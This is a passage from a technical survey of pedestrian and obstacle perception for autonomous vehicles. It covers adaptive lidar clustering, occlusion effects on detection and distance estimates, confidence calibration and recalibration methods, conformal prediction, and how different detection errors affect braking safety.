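| 80 m | 1.19 m | 5 | 6 |
| 100 m | 1.48 m | 5 | 4 |

The algorithm now finds her at 80 m, where fixed settings (ε = 0.5 m, minPts = 10) missed her, but it still misses her at 100 m. Near the vehicle, minPts rises to 25, which helps reject snow and spray. At 80 m, however, ε is large enough that the algorithm would merge her with a car a metre away.

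The published formula increases ε only with the horizontal spacing. This works for the example lidar because five horizontal steps cover 0.85°, more than the 0.4° between scan lines. If the lines were 1° apart, the algorithm would no longer join them beyond about 29 m. Duan and colleagues use a simpler rule for their survey data, increasing ε in proportion to distance and choosing the minPts value that best separates the clusters in each region.

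### Clustering in a range image

Other methods arrange the points by beam direction in a range image, in which each pixel stores a distance. The neighbours of a point are then the adjacent pixels, so the software does not have to search the whole point cloud for them. Ji, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Denoising-Enhanced LiDAR Odometry for Degeneration Resilience in Diverse Terrains*, describe a common version called depth clustering. For two adjacent beams separated by an angle α, with a longer distance a and a shorter distance b, it calculates:

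β = arctan(b·sin α / (a − b·cos α))

The angle β lies between the longer of two adjacent lidar beams and the line connecting the points they hit. A large β means that the points probably lie on one surface, so the algorithm joins them if β exceeds a threshold such as 10°. Suppose one beam hits the pedestrian at 20 m and the next, 0.17° to the side, hits a wall at 21 m. β is then 3.4°, so the algorithm separates the points. If the two beams instead hit points on her coat that differ in depth by 3 cm, β is 63° and the algorithm joins them.

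Depth clustering can also separate a pedestrian from a car beside her. At 20 m, about six beams pass through a 0.4 m gap between them and hit the background, so no pixel on her is adjacent to one on the car. But the car behind the tree trunk still splits into two clusters, because the trunk's pixels lie between its visible parts. *FLIC* (2020) also compares pixels that are farther apart, which can reconnect parts of an object separated by an obstruction or missing echoes. It discards clusters with fewer than 100 points, though it recommends a lower minimum for poles and debris. On the example lidar, a pedestrian beyond about 20 m has fewer than 100 points.

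Ji and colleagues' own method applies Euclidean clustering to a small window of the range image. Its distance threshold is 1.2·b·sin α, slightly more than the expected spacing of points on a surface facing the lidar. They compared it with other methods on 200 relabelled frames from KITTI, a widely used collection of German road recordings, and graded each by how well its clusters overlapped the labelled boxes:

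| Method | Precision | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, full point cloud | 67.1% | 450.5 ms |
| DBSCAN, full point cloud | 22.5% | 405.5 ms |
| Depth clustering, range image | 41.1% | 1.4 ms |
| Euclidean, range image, fixed threshold | 43.1% | 4.1 ms |
| Euclidean, range image, adaptive threshold | 51.5% | 4.1 ms |

Adapting the threshold improved precision by 8 percentage points without increasing the processing time. The full Euclidean search was still more accurate, but it took over 400 ms, and the scans are 100 ms apart. Ji and colleagues attribute DBSCAN's poor result to the uneven density of points on each object. DBSCAN's result applies to fixed settings, which Ning and colleagues' formulas are meant to replace.

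Newer methods have reduced splitting more than merging. *Low Latency Instance Segmentation by Continuous Clustering for LiDAR Sensors* (2023) found that a wider search window greatly reduced splitting but did not solve merging, and that checking whether neighbouring surfaces formed a convex shape made little difference either. In *C-ARC*, Schroeder, Lichtenfeld and von Stryk (2026) improved on that method's scores on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a class label for every point. The splitting score fell from 65.2 to 47.8, but the merging score fell only from 23.7 to 21.6 (lower is better). They derived the true objects from the class labels using a distance of 0.5 m, so two people closer together than that probably count as one object, and the test would not penalise merging them.

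C-ARC is designed for lidars whose scan pattern never repeats. It keeps the points from a short time window, such as the last 0.1 or 0.3 seconds, and fragments of an object join up as more points arrive. But a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in 0.1 seconds, and C-ARC does not yet correct for this movement itself. Schroeder and colleagues show that the resulting distortion can connect separate objects until the displaced points leave the window. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) describes a separate step that can merge the parts of objects that remain split after clustering.

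### When one person stands behind another

In camera images, non-maximum suppression (NMS) can merge two people into one detection by deleting one of their boxes. If both boxes have width w and one is shifted sideways by x, their overlap (IoU) is (w − x)/(w + x). With an overlap limit of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box if the shift is less than a third of the width, or 17 cm for people half a metre wide. With a limit of 0.7, it deletes the box if the shift is less than about 9 cm. Distance does not change these figures because it shrinks the boxes and the shift together.

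At a shift of 17 cm, the person in front hides about two thirds of the one behind. NMS therefore mostly removes detections of people who are already hard to see, but it can do so even when the network gave those detections a high score. The visible strip might be the first sign that someone is about to step out.

A person farther back has a smaller box, which lowers its overlap with the box of the person in front. If the person in front is 20 m away, non-maximum suppression (NMS) with an overlap limit of 0.5 cannot delete a correctly sized box around someone of the same height more than about 28 m away. YOLO26's one-to-one head avoids these deletions by omitting NMS, but it still has to detect the second person from the visible strip.

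*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people hidden by a crowd from people hidden by objects such as cars and signs. Its categories do not show whether the network failed to find a person or non-maximum suppression deleted the person's box.

### How hidden legs change the estimated distance

A box that covers only the visible part of a pedestrian can make her seem much farther away. Suppose she stands 20 m ahead, and a parked car hides the lowest 0.8 m of her body. The box is then 45 pixels tall instead of 85. A system that calculates distance as fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is an assumed height of 1.7 m and h is the height of the box, places her at 38 m.

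Turkcan's system instead assumes that the person touches the ground at the bottom centre of the box. With a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, her feet would appear 75 pixels below the horizon, but the visible part of her ends 35 pixels below it, so this method places her 43 m away. Either error could make a vehicle brake too late.

The size of the error depends on whether the detector has learned to draw boxes around the whole body. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv8x on KITTI, where the hand-drawn boxes include hidden parts. The median height of the predicted boxes was almost exactly right, even for largely hidden pedestrians. However, 15% of the boxes around these pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for fully visible ones. Most of these short boxes had low confidence scores.

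Software that estimates a depth for every pixel tends to make the opposite error, because the nearest surface inside the box often belongs to the object in front. In one KITTI frame, the box height implied a distance of 20.8 m, while the depth map gave 13.6 m. Onyenweaku and colleagues use this disagreement to compute a score that identifies hidden pedestrians. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, the score ranked them correctly about 91% of the time. It has not been tested at night, in rain or in dense crowds. On a recording from their own robot, it worked no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

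Lidar still measures the distance to the visible surface correctly, but the hidden part returns no points. If the pedestrian's lower 0.8 m is hidden, she returns fewer than 10 points beyond about 47 m, instead of 64 m. A 4.5 m car seen squarely from behind may return points only from its rear, which puts the cluster's centre about 2 m too close to the sensor.

### Recall for partly hidden people

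Onyenweaku and colleagues found that YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians on KITTI, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. These figures mostly describe people close to the camera, since the visible pedestrians were 13 m away on average and the hidden ones 17 m. The detector had also been trained on other KITTI images. When the same researchers tested KITTI-trained detectors on street scenes from Lagos, mAP50 fell from 0.88 to 0.45, so miss rates on unfamiliar streets could be much higher.

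Older results suggest that detectors miss people much more often once more than about a third of the body is hidden. Feifel and colleagues list published results on CityPersons, a collection of European street images, as miss rates averaged over several false-alarm rates. BGCNet, a 2020 detector, had miss rates of 6.1% for people at least 90% visible, 8.0% for those 65–90% visible and 43.9% for those less than 65% visible. F2DNet, a 2022 detector, reduced the last figure to 32.6%.

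Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a score threshold of 0.25, two YOLOv12 models trained on COCO missed 19–20% of them. The miss rate was about 33 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle or knee than for people with that joint visible, but only 4–5 points higher for those with a hidden eye. A typical example of hidden legs is a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

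People with hidden ankles often have hidden knees and hips too, so hidden ankles alone do not cause all of that difference. The effect for eyes is small partly because the eyes of people facing away count as hidden, even when nothing stands in front of those people.

The way the test counts misses may also exaggerate the effect of hidden legs. COCO's boxes generally enclose only the visible part of a person. If a detector draws such a box around less than half of a person, the box's overlap with a full-body box is below 0.5, and the test counts a miss even though the detector found the person. A YOLOv12 model fine-tuned on CityPersons, which has full-body boxes, had an ankle difference of only 21 points. This smaller difference is consistent with the explanation, although the model's overall miss rate was slightly higher, at 23%.

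Recall by distance in metres is harder to find for recent detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included only pedestrians taller than 60 pixels, and in the example camera a pedestrian is that tall only within about 28 m. Their results are therefore little guide to recall at 60 m, where the same person is 28 pixels tall. Results at a given distance are also difficult to compare between cameras. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a pedestrian at 22 m is about 190 pixels tall in the CityPersons images, but the same pedestrian would be 77 pixels tall in the example camera. A team needs to measure recall by distance with its own camera and at the input size its detector uses.

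Training on artificially hidden people gave mixed results. Onyenweaku and colleagues covered parts of the training images with a grid, which raised YOLOv8x's mAP50 on difficult KITTI cases by 0.041. A similar method on CityPersons lowered the corresponding score by 0.004.

### When nothing is visible

When an object is partly hidden, a better detector might use the pixels or lidar echoes that remain. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, no light from her reaches the camera and no lidar pulse reaches her, so changing the network or lowering the detection threshold cannot reveal her. Recall figures generally leave out fully hidden pedestrians because annotators cannot see them to label them.

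The boundary between partial and full occlusion depends on the sensor's resolution. If only the top 20 cm of a pedestrian's head shows above a car at 60 m, the visible part is 3 pixels tall in the camera image and about 1 pixel tall at the detector's 640-pixel input. The lidar's scan lines are 42 cm apart at that distance, so they have roughly an even chance of missing the head entirely. Even if one hits, it would return only one or two points, too few to form a cluster.

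A tracker can keep a record of someone who was visible earlier, but not of a person who has been behind the van the whole time. The vehicle can still detect that the van blocks its view, and its planner has to choose a speed that allows for someone stepping out.

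## What a confidence score means and when it can be trusted

A camera detector's confidence score of 0.72 for a pedestrian means a 72% chance that the detection is correct only if the detector is calibrated. Calibration depends on the images as well as the detector, so a detector that is calibrated on clear afternoons may give the planner misleading scores on a wet night.

### What the score should match

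Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, define calibration by counting. Among 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, 90 should be correct. Formally, a detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, class y and box r:

P(m = 1 | p, y, r) = p

Here r is the box's position and size, and m is 1 if the box matches a real object of the same class with enough overlap. The condition must hold for large boxes in the middle of the image and for small boxes at the edge, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may first appear.

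The left-hand side is the detector's precision at that score. Küppers and colleagues explain that it cannot be recall, because a missed object has no score. A perfectly calibrated detector could therefore still miss half the pedestrians in the road.

A single confidence score cannot express all four things a planner needs: whether a reported object exists, whether its class is right, how accurate its box is, and whether the detector missed anything.

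YOLO's score combines how likely it is that an object is present with how likely it is that the object belongs to a given class. A score of 0.5 for "person" might come from a faint shadow, or from a solid figure that is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the vehicle should slow down for both of those. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector that outputs 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for an e-scooter rider. The study found that a detector's highest class probability often appears well calibrated when the others are not. It tested Faster R-CNN and DETR, whose class probabilities add up to 1. YOLO26 scores each class separately, so its scores for one box can add up to more or less than 1.

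Whether a box counts as correct depends on how much overlap the test requires. For the same Faster R-CNN detector, Küppers and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 19% when a correct box needed 60% overlap and 32% when it needed 75%.

An error of one or two pixels can decide whether a detection of a distant person counts as correct. A pedestrian 60 m away is about 3 pixels wide at a detector input of 640 pixels, so shifting the predicted box sideways by one pixel reduces its overlap with the true box to 50%, and shifting it by two reduces the overlap to 20%. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, measured this effect in infrared drone images of people. Among boxes with less than 50% overlap and no other person nearby to match, 84% counted as correct under a measure based on the distance between boxes. A low score from a calibrated detector may therefore mean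 that a distant pedestrian's box is slightly misplaced, even if she is certainly there.

*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) allows for either view of correctness. It uses a function to convert overlap into a degree of correctness, and the score should equal the average result. If the function is a step at 50%, the score is the chance that the box passes the overlap test. If the function leaves the overlap unchanged, the score is the expected overlap, with phantoms counting as zero. Expected overlap describes the box better but doesn't show how likely the object is to exist. A score of 0.70 could mean that an object is certain to be there with 70% overlap, or that there is a 78% chance of an object with 90% overlap.

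*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) reports several of these quantities separately for Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors on COCO. After the researchers corrected its scores, Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects, and 89.9% of its boxes matched an object. The matched boxes had an average overlap of 81.2%, and the scores differed from the actual overlap by 19.3 percentage points on average. A planner could not tell from the scores that the detector had missed 22.7% of the objects.

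### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. Researchers sort the boxes into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct boxes:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum is over all bins. Bin b contains n_b of the N boxes, acc_b is the share of those boxes that are correct, and conf_b is their average score.

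Because each bin counts in proportion to its number of boxes, a large number of near-zero scores can hide errors in the scores that matter. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes:

| Score | Boxes | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The ECE across all boxes is only 0.02, but a vehicle with a score threshold of 0.25 uses just the 100 boxes in the second row. Their scores are 20 percentage points too high, so the ECE for those boxes is 0.20.

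Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the boxes with a score of 0.75 surround nearby people and 90% of those are correct, while the other half surround distant people and 60% are correct. Overall, 75% are correct, so the bin contributes no error even though the scores for distant people are 15 points too high. Küppers and colleagues designed detection ECE (D-ECE) to expose such errors by sorting the boxes by position and size as well as score:

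D-ECE = Σ (n_c / N) · |prec_c − conf_c|

Each cell c contains boxes with similar scores, positions and sizes, and prec_c is their precision. On COCO, the error of R-FCN, one of the detectors tested, increased towards the edges of the image.

Finer sorting leaves fewer boxes in each cell. Five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 3,125 cells. Küppers and colleagues ignore cells with fewer than 8 boxes, but even with 8, a cell's measured precision is typically off by about 17 percentage points when the true value is 60%. They warn against comparing D-ECE values computed with different numbers of bins or box properties. The name can also cause confusion, because Kuzucu and colleagues, like several other groups, use "D-ECE" for a version that sorts boxes by score alone.

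Popordanoska and colleagues avoid fixed bins by comparing each box with all the others and giving more weight to those with similar scores. The result then depends less on where the bin edges fall, but boxes with near-zero scores can still dominate the average.

### YOLO's low calibration error at night

Mahin and colleagues, who tested detectors on the ACDC images, found that YOLO's ECE stayed below 0.03 in all weather. At night, mAP50 fell by more than half, yet all three YOLO models had a lower ECE than in clear weather:

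| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that YOLO's scores remain reliable in bad weather. This would be surprising for detectors trained only on clear daytime images, and the example of 1,000 boxes suggests another explanation. Researchers usually keep boxes with very low scores when they calculate average precision, because those boxes can add recall. If Mahin and colleagues used the same boxes for ECE, most of the scores were probably near zero and most of the boxes wrong, so the ECE would be low even if the confident detections were poorly calibrated. They describe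 equal-width bins but give neither the number of bins nor a score cut-off, so this explanation is an inference.

The hidden error could be large. YOLO11m's reported precision and recall at night imply about 4.6 boxes per image. If the ECE calculation included 100 boxes per image, a common limit for average precision, those 4.6 would be less than 5% of them. An ECE of 0.014 would then allow an average error of up to 31 percentage points in the boxes a vehicle would use.

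Low-scoring boxes could also explain why ECE fell at night. Suppose darkness changes the example to 950 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are still correct, and 50 with a score of 0.80, of which 27 are correct. The confident boxes are now 26 points overconfident instead of 20, but ECE falls from 0.020 to 0.013 because there are fewer confident boxes.

The comparison between detectors may have the same weakness. Few of DETR's boxes were correct at night, so an average gap of 0.58 requires many boxes with high scores. The difference between DETR and YOLO may partly reflect which boxes each detector kept.

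Alternatively, YOLO's scores may have been reliable. YOLO11m's precision for people hardly changed at night, so darkness may have made it report fewer people without making its scores less accurate. Recalculating ECE for each class, using only boxes above the vehicle's threshold, would help settle this.

### Other problems with D-ECE

A score cut-off excludes the near-zero boxes, but the choice of cut-off can determine which detector appears best calibrated. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that studies often calculate D-ECE for boxes with scores above 0.30. Of the five detectors they compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. The same studies calculate average precision from the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, so their accuracy and calibration results describe different sets of boxes. For each detector, Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose a cut-off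 that balances misses, phantoms and inaccurate boxes on validation images, and measure both accuracy and calibration at that cut-off.

They also object that D-ECE ignores how well a box fits. D-ECE reaches zero if every correct box scores 1 and every other box scores 0. With a required overlap of 50%, a box that overlaps a car by 48% should then score 0, the same as a box on an empty road. Their alternative, LaECE0, compares the score with the overlap, so the ideal score for this box is 0.48.

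Poorly trained detectors have also made some calibration methods look better than they are. Cal-DETR adds calibration to the training of Deformable DETR. In published results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from mostly German cities, Cal-DETR had a calibration error (D-ECE) of 8.4%, compared with 13.8% for ordinary Deformable DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer on larger images, the error fell to 4.0% for Cal-DETR and 2.9% for ordinary Deformable DETR.

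### Correcting the scores after training

Kuzucu and colleagues recommend correcting the scores after training (post-hoc recalibration). A team runs the detector on labelled images held out from training and fits a function that converts each raw score into a corrected one. This requires very little computation. On COCO, the ordinary Deformable DETR detector had a D-ECE of 12.8% without correction, and Cal-DETR had 8.7%. Two simple corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, reduced Deformable DETR's D-ECE to 0.9% and 1.3%, respectively.

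The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which changes all scores with one number T. It converts the score p to log-odds z, divides by T and converts the result back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)), q = σ(z / T), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

In the example, boxes with a score of 0.80 are correct 60% of the time. A temperature of 3.4 lowers their score to 0.60, but it also raises the score of the 0.01 boxes to 0.21, although only 1% of them are correct. A temperature fitted to all 1,000 boxes would be a compromise between the two groups.

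Platt scaling adds a second number, b, giving q = σ(a·z + b). With a = 0.84 and b = −0.75, it converts a score of 0.80 to 0.60 and leaves a score of 0.01 almost unchanged. It still assumes that the corrected log-odds are a linear function of the raw ones.

Isotonic regression assumes only that boxes with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as boxes with lower scores. Suppose four equal groups of boxes have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 30%, 45%, 41% and 60% of them are correct. The drop from 45% to 41% violates the assumption, so isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both a corrected score of 0.43. Because the method assumes so little, it needs more labelled boxes, and in a small sample it may fit chance variations.

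On Cityscapes, LaECE0 was 20.3% without correction, 20.9% with ordinary temperature scaling, 9.6% with Platt scaling and 9.0% with isotonic regression. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the last two methods separately for each class and left out low-scoring boxes that would otherwise dominate the fit, which accounts for part of the improvement. Isotonic regression also reduced LaECE0 for 14 detectors on COCO, from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. None of the 14 was a YOLO model, but the method needs only boxes and scores, so it should also work with YOLO.

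A correction based only on the score cannot fix errors that depend on an object's size in the image. Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 11.4% for SSD, an older single-pass detector, with boxes grouped by score, width and height. A correction using only the score reduced this to 10.7%, while one that also used width and height reduced it to 4.7%. This suggests that a vehicle should correct the scores of small, distant pedestrians separately from those of large, nearby ones.

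Recalibration also changes which detections pass a fixed threshold. If a team corrects a score of 0.80 to 0.60 and leaves the vehicle's threshold at 0.70, the vehicle will ignore detections it previously used.

A correction also depends on the detector's other settings. Huseljic and colleagues note that score thresholds and non-maximum suppression (NMS) can bias a calibration test because they remove boxes. If NMS leaves two boxes with a score of 0.80 on every pedestrian, at most one box in each pair counts as correct, so precision at that score cannot exceed 50%. A stricter overlap limit could remove the duplicates and raise precision without changing any score. A team that changes the NMS settings or switches between YOLO26's two heads should therefore fit the correction again.

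### Recalibration in fog

Recalibrated scores are accurate only if boxes with a given raw score are correct as often on the road as in the validation images. If 60% of boxes scoring 0.80 are correct by day but only 40% at night, a correction fitted on daytime images still changes 0.80 to 0.60 at night.

Kuzucu and colleagues showed that a correction fitted to images from a different dataset can make confidence scores less well calibrated. They fitted isotonic regression to Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs, and applied it to Deformable DETR on COCO. D-ECE rose from 12.8% to 14.2%, whereas a correction fitted to COCO images reduced it to 1.3%.

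They found much less harm in simulated fog. They fitted corrections on clear Cityscapes images and tested them on the same streets with software-generated fog at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. They also tested 15 types of image corruption, including noise, blur, frost and snow. The table gives calibration error as LaECE0, together with an accuracy error that combines misses, phantoms and inaccurate boxes. All values are percentages, and lower is better:

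| Correction | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | Calibration error, corruptions | Accuracy error, clear | Accuracy error, fog | Accuracy error, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 57.2 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 80.8 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 57.2 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 | 56.8 | 69.5 | 80.5 |

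With isotonic regression, fog raised the calibration error by 1 percentage point and the accuracy error by almost 13 points. The detector probably missed more objects, but its confidence scores for the objects it still reported were about as accurate as before. The same may have happened with YOLO on ACDC, so this result makes Mahin and colleagues' conclusion more plausible.

However, the fog was mild. Even at a visibility of 150 m, an object 25 m away keeps about 61% of its contrast, and the software adds no camera noise or water on the lens. The other corruptions nearly doubled the calibration error, but it stayed below the uncorrected error. These results support applying a correction fitted in clear weather to light fog, but they provide little evidence about fog with a visibility of 50 m or a rainy night.

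A team could fit separate corrections for day, night, rain and fog. It would need labelled images for each condition, and the vehicle would have to recognise the condition to choose the right correction.

A detector's confidence scores give some indication that an image is unfamiliar. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) subtract each box's score from 1 and average the three lowest results. If the average exceeds a limit, the system rejects the whole image. For Faster R-CNN, stronger image corruption raised this average, and the detector was less accurate on images with higher averages.

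This method works best when every familiar image contains objects that the detector recognises confidently, but an image of an empty road contains none. Oksuz and colleagues set the limit by blanking out the labelled objects in ordinary images and treating the results as examples to reject. The system could therefore reject a clear image of an empty road, or give it the same value as an image in which fog hides a pedestrian.

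### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several detectors and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If four out of five detectors draw a box around a pedestrian and the fifth does not, the system can keep the detection but lower its confidence score.

Disagreement between detectors can expose errors only if the detectors make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 30% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian only 2.7% of the time. If fog hides the same pedestrians from all three, they all miss the same 30% and don't disagree about them. Detectors trained on the same clear images are likely to share many failures. Training on bad-weather images or adding a different type of sensor should help more than adding another copy of the same network.

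An ensemble's scores still need calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues tested an ensemble of two accurate detectors, Co-DETR and EVA, on COCO. Its calibration error (LaECE0) was 10.6%, almost the same as Co-DETR's 10.8%. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 7.3% for the ensemble and 6.7% for Co-DETR alone. The ensemble was slightly more accurate than either detector. The test did not include bad weather.

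### Conformal prediction for boxes

Conformal prediction can add a margin to a detector's box so that the larger box contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any detector and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. A simple version has four steps:

1. Collect n labelled pedestrians whom the detector found in images not used for training.
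2. For each pedestrian, measure how far the sides of the predicted box would have to move outwards, all by the same number of pixels, to contain the true box.
3. Sort these margins from smallest to largest and choose the one at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add the chosen margin to every side of each new box.

With 99 pedestrians, the chosen margin is the 90th smallest. A margin of 6 pixels, on a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, would add 12 cm on each side of a pedestrian at 20 m and 36 cm at 60 m.

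The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the pedestrians doesn't affect the probabilities. A new pedestrian's required margin is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the enlarged box contains her.

A change in weather breaks this assumption. If all 99 pedestrians come from clear days and rain makes the boxes less accurate, a new pedestrian in the rain is more likely to need a larger margin than most of the 99 did. The enlarged boxes then contain fewer than 90% of the true boxes, and the method has no way to alert the vehicle. Using 99 consecutive frames of one person also breaks the assumption, because those frames provide little evidence of how accurately the detector draws boxes around other people.

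Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is only an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in nine appears at night, the method could cover 95% of pedestrians by day and only 50% at night and still reach 90% overall. A team can calculate a separate margin for each condition, but each condition then needs enough labelled pedestrians, at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

The margin does not help pedestrians whom the detector misses. Other conformal methods choose a score threshold that keeps the expected share of misses below a limit. They also require exchangeability, and they cannot meet the limit if the detector produces no box for too many people.

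### What can replace a score for a lidar cluster

A clustering algorithm outputs groups of points without a confidence score. A planner can still use the number of points in a cluster, the strength of its echoes and how long it persists to estimate whether it is a real object.

The number of points is useful only in comparison with the number that a solid object would return. For a surface of width W and height H that faces the lidar at distance R, the expected number is:

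n_exp = W·H / (R²·Δφ·Δα)

Here Δφ and Δα are the horizontal and vertical angles between beams, in radians. With beams 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a solid surface half a metre square returns about 750 points at 4 m. A cluster of 15 snow echoes spread over the same area has only 2% as many points, so it is unlikely to be solid. At 80 m, a whole pedestrian returns about 6 points, so losing two by chance removes a third of them. The comparison therefore works best close to the vehicle, where most false echoes from weather occur.

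A cluster with few points may still be a real object, such as a bush, a wire fence or a pedestrian in fog. If other beams aimed at the cluster hit something farther away, the cluster probably has gaps, as a cloud of snowflakes or a bush does. If those beams returned nothing at all, fog or dark clothing may have made the echoes too weak to detect.

High intensity, after correction for distance, is good evidence of a solid object. Low intensity is weaker evidence of a phantom, because dark clothing and fog also lower the intensity of returns from real objects. The software therefore needs an estimate of visibility to calculate the expected intensity.

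Requiring a detection to persist across several frames helps reject random snow echoes. But spray and exhaust can also last for many frames, so a tracker should not count each frame as independent evidence that the object is real.

A team could combine these measurements with an extended form of Platt scaling:

q = σ(w0 + w1·ln(n / n_exp) + w2·I + w3·k)

Here n is the number of points in the cluster, I is the corrected intensity and k is the number of recent frames that contained the cluster. The team would fit the weights w0 to w3 to clusters that people had labelled as real or false. The result q estimates the probability that the object exists but does not indicate its class.

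Such an estimate would depend on the weather, as a recalibrated camera score does. Suppose that in clear-weather recordings, 100 clusters have between 2% and 10% of the expected points, and 80 of them are real bushes, fences or partly hidden people. If snow adds 400 false clusters in the same range, only 80 of the 500 (16%) are real, but weights fitted in clear weather would still give each cluster a probability of about 80%.

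## Which errors endanger a vehicle, and whether it notices them

A detector's mAP gives every missed object of a class the same weight, whether it is in the vehicle's lane or behind a fence. It also doesn't reflect how the misses are spread over time. Suppose ten pedestrians are each visible for 100 frames, and a detector reports them in 900 of the 1,000 cases, for a recall of 90%. It may have missed each person in one frame out of ten, leaving gaps that a tracker can bridge, or it may have missed one person in all 100 frames, in which case the vehicle could hit that person.

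The danger of an error depends mainly on how much braking distance it removes and whether later frames correct it. By that measure, persistently missing an object in the vehicle's path is the worst error, followed by late detection, flicker, a changing class, a wrong position or speed, and phantom detections. This ranking is a judgement, and traffic can change it. For example, a phantom detection on a crowded motorway may do more harm than a second of flicker on an empty street.

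### From persistent misses to phantoms

A persistent miss has the same cause in every frame. In fog at dusk, for example, a stalled car without lights may have too little contrast for the camera detector, and its dark, wet paint may reflect too little light for the lidar. If both sensors keep missing the car, the approaching vehicle hits it without braking.

Late detection leaves some time to brake, but each lost metre raises the impact speed. Suppose a car at 50 km/h takes 0.3 seconds to process a detection and start braking, then slows at 7 m/s²:

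| Distance at first detection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops 7 m short of the pedestrian |
| 15 m | Hits her at 23 km/h |
| 10 m | Hits her at 38 km/h |

Flicker occurs when a detector finds an object in some frames and misses it in others, often because the confidence score hovers around the threshold. To avoid tracking false detections, a tracker may ignore a new object until it has appeared in, for example, three frames in a row. If the detector finds a pedestrian in each frame independently, confirmation takes 3.7 frames on average at a 90% detection rate and 14 frames at 50%. At ten frames per second, the difference is about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

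When an object's label changes between frames, it misleads the planner about what the object will do next. Someone pushing a bicycle may be labelled a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next. A cyclist in the neighbouring lane will probably ride straight on, while a pedestrian there is probably crossing. Software that starts a new track for each new label also loses its measurement of the person's speed.

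A position error can make an obstacle appear to be outside the vehicle's path. If a camera has turned by 1° in its mount, a broken-down car 60 m ahead appears about a metre to one side of its true position, perhaps on the hard shoulder instead of in the lane. At 20 m the error is 35 cm, so the software may correct the mistake, but the vehicle then has little room to brake. Speed errors, such as those caused by merging a pedestrian with a parked car, have similar effects.

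Phantoms rank last because an unnecessary slowdown is seldom dangerous in itself. The main risk is being hit from behind. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a cloud of spray, and another car follows one second (28 m) behind. If the phantom disappears after a second, the gap is still 21 m when a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time starts to brake. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the following driver needs a gap of 42 m to avoid a collision, even when braking equally hard.

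The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into phantom braking in Teslas on 16 February 2022, after owners' complaints had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints and gives 29 June 2026 as the closing date. The case covered 695,000 vehicles, and the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard was low and reports had fallen steeply, according to Quartz (2026). This gives some support for ranking phantom detections as less dangerous than missed ones, at least for the kind of braking those owners experienced.

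Phantom detections can also do harm indirectly. Engineers who want to prevent false braking raise thresholds or add delays, and either change can make the system late to detect a real obstacle.

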